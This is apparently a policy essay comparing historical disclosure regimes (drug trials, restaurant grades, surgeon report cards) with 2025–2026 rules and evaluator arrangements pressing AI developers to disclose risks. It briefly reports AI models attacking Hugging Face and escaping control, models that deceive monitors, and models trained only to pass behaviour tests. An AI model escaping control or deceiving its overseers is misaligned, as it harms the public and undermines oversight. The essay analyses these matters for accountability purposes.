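Drug companies could once publish the trials that succeeded and say nothing about the others. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the US regulator's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published about them. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies had published 37 of those. Companies never published 22 of the other 36, published 11 in a form that made them look positive, and reported only 3 as the failures or doubtful results they were. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51 percent.

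The US government opened a public register of clinical trials in 2000, but many drug companies ignored it. In September 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would soon refuse to publish any trial whose sponsor had not registered it publicly in advance. Companies needed those journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs. Between May and October 2005, as the deadline passed, the number of trials in the register rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

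Registration makes it harder to hide a trial or change its purpose later. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, it has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one apparent benefit. Without a register, the researchers could claim that this outcome had been their main interest from the start.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent). The paper found no change in how often trials used a placebo, and found that industry co-sponsorship made no difference.

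The register opened in 2000, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes around that time. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which left new drugs less room to help, and earlier researchers may already have found the easiest gains. Larger trials also tend to give less favourable results. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant result on the main outcome in only 41 of 120 very large trials, and 33 of those favoured the treatment. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* found that the share of fertility trials without a significant result rose from 60 percent in 2010–2015 to 75 percent in 2021–2025, though the earlier period contains only five trials. Leading journals required registration throughout those years, so its introduction can't explain the rise.

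Kaplan and Irvin's data do offer some evidence that registration had an effect. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Turner and colleagues repeated their study for newer antidepressants. Companies had published 7 of 15 unsuccessful trials as unsuccessful, still less than half but much better than the 3 of 36 in the original study.

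Sponsors can register a trial without reporting its results. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many trials to post their results within a year of finishing, and allows fines of $10,000 a day. But it achieved less in years than editors who could reject articles had achieved in five months. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 64 percent of them, including 41 percent on time. The government had not fined anyone.

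### Grades, report cards and small print

Disclosure can also look more successful than it was. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene at the entrance. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, customers paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20 percent. For years, advocates of simple public grades often cited the case.

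Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-analysed the effect of Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades in 2019 with better hospital data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, and hospital admissions fell as the outbreak faded. They fell similarly in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but higher scores don't prove it, because an inspector may hesitate to give 89 points when an A requires 90.

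In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. In New York, the death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell by 41 percent in three years. But the adjustment was imperfect, so surgeons had a reason to avoid the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 2 percent risk of dying and 10 with a 20 percent risk. Turning away those ten would lower the surgeon's expected death rate from 3.8 to 2 percent without any improvement in the surgery.

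In a survey in Pennsylvania, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) used national records of elderly patients to study everyone who might have needed the operation, including those who never got it. They found that public report cards on heart surgery helped match patients with suitable hospitals but also led surgeons to avoid difficult cases. Overall, costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest, at least in the first few years. A developer that must publish its failure rate could similarly lower it by having its chatbot decline hard questions it might have answered usefully.

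In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure usually fails because people don't read disclosures, don't understand those they read, and can't use what they understand. One study that tracked visitors to online software shops found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Lawmakers like disclosure rules anyway because they cost the government almost nothing.

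This is a strong argument against giving long documents to ordinary consumers, but it is weaker where someone else reads the documents for them. Sommer conceded that most individual investors rarely looked at company filings, but analysts did, and the resulting price changes affected every investor. Consumers also don't need expertise to use a letter grade, though the Los Angeles case shows how little a clear grade can achieve.

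### What made silence expensive

The table compares the cases on four conditions that recur where sellers disclosed information. The entries are judgments, and other readers of the same history might change some of them.

| Case | Comparable measure | Gatekeeper with something to withhold | Penalty for silence | First to disclose protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forceps | No | No | No | No |
| American remedies after 1906 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
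| British remedies before 1941 | Partly | No | No | No |
| AES contest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company accounts after 1934 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registration of trials after 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results of trials under the 2007 law | Yes | No | On paper | Partly |
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surgeons' report cards | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The restaurants and surgeons met nearly all the conditions, yet disclosure had doubtful benefits in one case and did more harm than good in the other. The conditions help explain how an industry comes to disclose, but they don't ensure that disclosure helps. Nine cases are also too few to show which conditions are necessary, especially since it would be easy to find nine industries that didn't disclose.

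Without a common measure, a seller can meet a demand for openness with whatever figure makes its product look best. When doctors in Kentucky asked medical journals to help suppress secret remedies, *Our Friends from “Kaintuck”* (1908) replied that the journal would gladly help as soon as the profession could agree on what a secret remedy was. The reply was a joke and an excuse, but the profession did lack an agreed definition. NIST avoided this problem by putting every cipher through the same contest. If two AI developers each report an error rate on their own questions, customers learn very little about which chatbot is better.

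The gatekeepers that got sellers to disclose controlled something the sellers badly wanted, such as a page in a journal or a place on the stock exchange, and could refuse it without much harm to themselves. An AI developer that sells subscriptions directly to the public faces no obvious gatekeeper of this kind, but one that wants to sell to hospitals or government departments may face several.

Sellers disclosed when they expected penalties to be enforced. A fine of $10,000 a day costs a seller nothing if the government never imposes it, whereas a journal editor could immediately reject a paper about an unregistered clinical trial.

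Sommer described the disadvantage of disclosing first. In the 1960s some companies with several lines of business began to publish the profits of each, and rivals could learn from them while disclosing nothing themselves. A common deadline reduces that disadvantage. If five companies must publish on the same day, each reveals something but also learns about the other four. The company with the most profitable secret still loses more than the others, so it has the strongest reason to oppose the rule.

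## Rules and outside checks that press AI developers to disclose

Sellers in earlier industries usually disclosed more after someone gained the power to refuse them something or to punish them for withholding information. Governments, evaluators, investors and employees have begun to gain this power over AI developers, but much of what they learn never reaches the public.

### California's safety law

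California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they identify and limit catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must also cover models a company uses internally.

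With each new model, these developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can satisfy this duty. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index had published results of risk tests at release. The duty could therefore increase disclosure substantially, though a summary can leave out a lot.

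Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later check whether a redaction protected a secret or only hid something embarrassing.

Other information goes only to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to National Law Review. Large developers also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts these reports from public-records requests. The state is due to begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027.

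A large developer that fails to make a required disclosure can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue to enforce it. Even the smallest company that the law counts as large earns that much in less than a day.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the law's first major test. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

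*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger. But it had also already suffered the bad publicity, so a wider reporting duty would mostly have exposed incidents at other companies that the public did not yet know about.

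SB 53 also binds a company to its own framework. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes this as a possible breach. If it is, a company that had promised less would have complied, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the next framework vague.

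California can also subpoena internal documents that SB 53 does not require OpenAI to publish. The attorney general opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). No court has tested these accusations yet.

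### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety plans but allows redactions. As signed, it gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These duties were due to begin in January 2027, so the law has not yet required any disclosures.

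The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must give technical documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public sees little of this information.

The public does see a summary of the training data. The European Commission's template asks large developers to name the top 10 percent of the internet domains they collected text from, by amount of content. A newspaper could learn from this that a developer had used its website heavily, but not which articles the developer kept or how often it repeated them in training.

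A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the Commission a report on each of their most powerful models and have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit this duty better than California's, because this one doesn't require an injury. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to report an escape during testing. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

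Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first real test of these powers.

### xAI's fight over training data

California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. According to the legislative digest on CalMatters, it requires developers to post documentation about the data behind any generative AI system released to Californians since 2022. They have to say, among other things, where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they bought or licensed any of it. The law has no explicit exception for trade secrets. It also sets no fine, so the state would have to enforce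 it through its general law against unfair business practices.

xAI sued in December 2025 to stop the law. It argued that California was destroying the value of its trade secrets without compensation, forcing it to speak, and leaving it to guess how much detail was enough. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. No final judgment seems to have followed by early December.

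The law requires only a "high-level summary", which weakens xAI's argument but also makes the law less useful. A developer that writes "public web pages, some of them under copyright" doesn't reveal how it built its training data, but it also tells an author almost nothing about whether it used her books. Requiring developers to list every source would help the author more, but it would also make xAI's argument much stronger.

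### Who edits the evaluator

A company's own summary is hard to believe if nobody else has seen what it summarises. An independent evaluator, a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims, can make the summary easier to believe. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing such evaluators inside the leading companies and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

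Both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would reduce leaks but also stop the same person from comparing two companies.

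Another source told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, a developer's training method might be both its best trade secret and the reason its model deceives monitors. Some experts also worried that, without agreed standards or laws, the companies could dictate how evaluators examine them.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by October 8. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and usually removes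 only secret details.

On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that six METR staff received company hardware and office space. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Under the terms reported in Ukrainian in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture. The terms also let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

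METR published its first findings under these terms three weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because this confidential material could help rival developers move faster.

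Even so, METR's access revealed something the public would not otherwise have learned. In August, Anthropic's public risk report had said that AI was speeding up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR saw, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

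The public sentence fairly stated the central estimate, but it would have been equally true if the factor had been 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned of this disagreement only because METR had seen both versions and was free to say so.

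Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic also pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). If Accenture wants its contract renewed, it has a reason to be lenient.

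A developer can suspend the accounts of outside researchers who probe its model without an invitation, or sue them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours to protect these researchers from retaliation.

### Publishing evidence before there is a standard

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Accountants can audit a company's books because there are rules for keeping them, but Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might escape human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught their models to do well on those tests. Most of their safety claims are also too vague to confirm or refute.

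An evaluator's verdict therefore has little value by itself, and Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. She expects three benefits. Companies would learn from one another's safety work, which is legally and socially difficult to share privately. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a disaster but gain less from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator was thorough or just friendly to the company.

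Cotra accepts that companies' secrets will prevent full openness. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

Readers of METR's November report on Anthropic can't do that, which may be because its subject is different. Details of a past attack embarrass a developer but don't help its rivals much, whereas evidence about how AI speeds up research might help them a great deal. Cotra's proposal therefore seems most practical for incidents and failed safeguards. It is hardest to follow for the fast-growing abilities that worry her most, because companies earn money from those abilities.

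### What only the government sees

The US government also examines models before their release, under a voluntary framework it completed in summer 2026. According to The Next Web, an earlier plan for a mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day window. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House would share the framework's details only with participating companies. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

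More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

A secret review can still protect people. If officials discover that a new model can break into hospital networks, and the developer fixes most of the problem before release, patients are safer. But a hospital that later considers buying the model doesn't know whether officials looked at hospital networks, what they found, or what remains unfixed. It might take the release as a sign of official approval, though the review was voluntary and nobody outside it knows what counts as passing.

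Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now runs a licensing system in practice. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Nolan (2026) describes the worry that the briefed companies gain a head start. Nolan also quotes Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, who wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned".

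The government has good reason to keep the framework's test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to pass, and criminals might learn which attacks to try. But neither risk is a reason to hide the rules for what counts as a failure.

### What investors must hear

AI developers rarely face as much legal risk for a blog post about safety as for the document they must file to sell shares to the American public for the first time. That document describes the company's business, accounts and main risks. If it contains a material falsehood, or omits a material fact that it should have included, investors who lose money can sue. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, as they usually must for other statements. The directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

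IT之家 reports that Anthropic's planned offering could value it at more than $2 trillion, and that its presentation to investors dealt at length with safety. Companies often protect themselves by warning investors of everything that might go wrong, but American courts have held that a warning can mislead if it describes as merely possible something that has already happened. A developer would therefore be taking a legal risk if it wrote that its agents "could" escape from a test when they already had.

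Some filings contain figures that developers seldom publish elsewhere. MiniMax, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, disclosed revenue of about $53 million and a loss of about $512 million for the first nine months of 2025. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, disclosed that 62 percent of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft. In an October 2026 filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

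Anthropic's figure is more credible than an advertisement because publishing a false one could be expensive. It is also flattering, and it doesn't reveal to rivals how Anthropic achieved it. The public would have learned more about whether this code was speeding up research from the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report a few weeks later.

Securities law protects investors, whose interests differ from everyone else's. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, explain that information is material if omitting it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. Suppose a chatbot gives a few hundred people harmful medical advice, and its developer, a company worth $2 trillion, expects to pay $2 million in settlements. That is one millionth of the company's value, so its lawyers might leave the matter out, even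 though a patient would consider it very important.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can disclose information that official documents omit. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Soon after OpenAI dropped these terms, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, which Computer Weekly quotes. They were willing to raise concerns first with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, but wanted to remain free to speak publicly until there was a proper process for raising concerns with those bodies.

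SB 53 grants part of this by banning retaliation against certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and by requiring large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to the law firm Steptoe, and National Law Review adds that those who win can recover their lawyers' fees. US federal law already protects people who give trade secrets to the authorities in confidence to report a suspected crime, so employees don't need permission to do this.

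SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow, however. It covers only employees whose job involves critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An engineer who builds data centres and overhears something alarming may have to rely on more general laws. SB 53 protects disclosures only to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company (Morrison Foerster), so it would not protect the employees who told Axios in November about uncontrollable models. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, for instance when officials have failed to act.

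Nobody can count the disclosures these laws have produced, because most would be confidential. The laws' main effect may be to make executives less sure that they can keep an incident hidden.

### How these pressures compare

The table shows how well each source of pressure meets the four conditions that mattered in medicine, finance and other trades. As before, some entries are debatable.

| Source of pressure | Comparable measure | Gatekeeper with something to withhold | Penalty for silence | First to disclose protected |
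|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | Small fine | Partly |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | Small fine | Partly |
| EU AI Act | Partly | Yes | Large fine | Partly |
| AB 2013 | Partly | No | Weak | Partly |
| Evaluators inside companies | No | No | Bad publicity | No |
| US pre-release testing | Unknown | In practice | Unclear | Yes |
| Share offerings | For accounts | Yes | Lawsuits | Yes |
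| Whistleblower protection | No | No | Higher risk of exposure | Employees only |

The EU comes closest to meeting all four conditions for safety information, because it can keep a model off a large market. The US government has similar power in practice, and a developer can disclose information to it without revealing anything to rivals. But neither government shares much of what it learns. Reporting laws only partly protect the first company to disclose, because each company decides how much to redact and a candid one still reveals more than the others.

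Comparable measures of safety are rare. Suppose one developer monitors 90 percent of its agents' activity and reports 18 serious incidents, while another monitors 5 percent and reports 2. If incidents are equally common in unmonitored activity, the first company had about 20 and the second about 40. A newspaper that compared the two reports would call the second company safer, which would tempt the first to monitor less. A rule requiring companies to report how much they monitor, along with what they find, would remove much of that temptation.

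### Security, cost and box-ticking

Developers object that disclosure endangers security. Every evaluator with a company laptop is another person a spy could bribe or hack, and a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could guide an attacker. These are good arguments against publishing everything, and all the reporting laws except AB 2013 explicitly allow for them. They are weaker arguments against publishing how many incidents occurred or whether a model crossed a threshold. METR's right to describe and criticise redactions is a useful compromise, because it makes excessive redaction embarrassing without revealing what the company removed.

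Compliance costs burden small companies more. A cost of $5 million a year is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.05 percent for one that earns $10 billion. SB 53 therefore exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to revise them as the technology changes. A threshold based on computing power could miss a model that acquired dangerous abilities through distillation with little computing power.

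Companies may also treat disclosure as paperwork, publishing frameworks that describe committees and procedures but don't show whether the companies' safeguards work. Better rules can require results instead, but companies may then choose easy tests, much as surgeons whose patients' death rates were published avoided the sickest patients. Outside evaluators can choose harder tests, although Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both their independence and the state of their science.

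Incidents can show whether developers' required disclosures are informative. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators could compare what OpenAI had published about its safeguards with its internal records from the time. If the published documents had described the weakness that the models exploited, the reporting rules were working and someone failed to act on the disclosure. If only the internal records described it, the rules had let OpenAI leave out the most important information.
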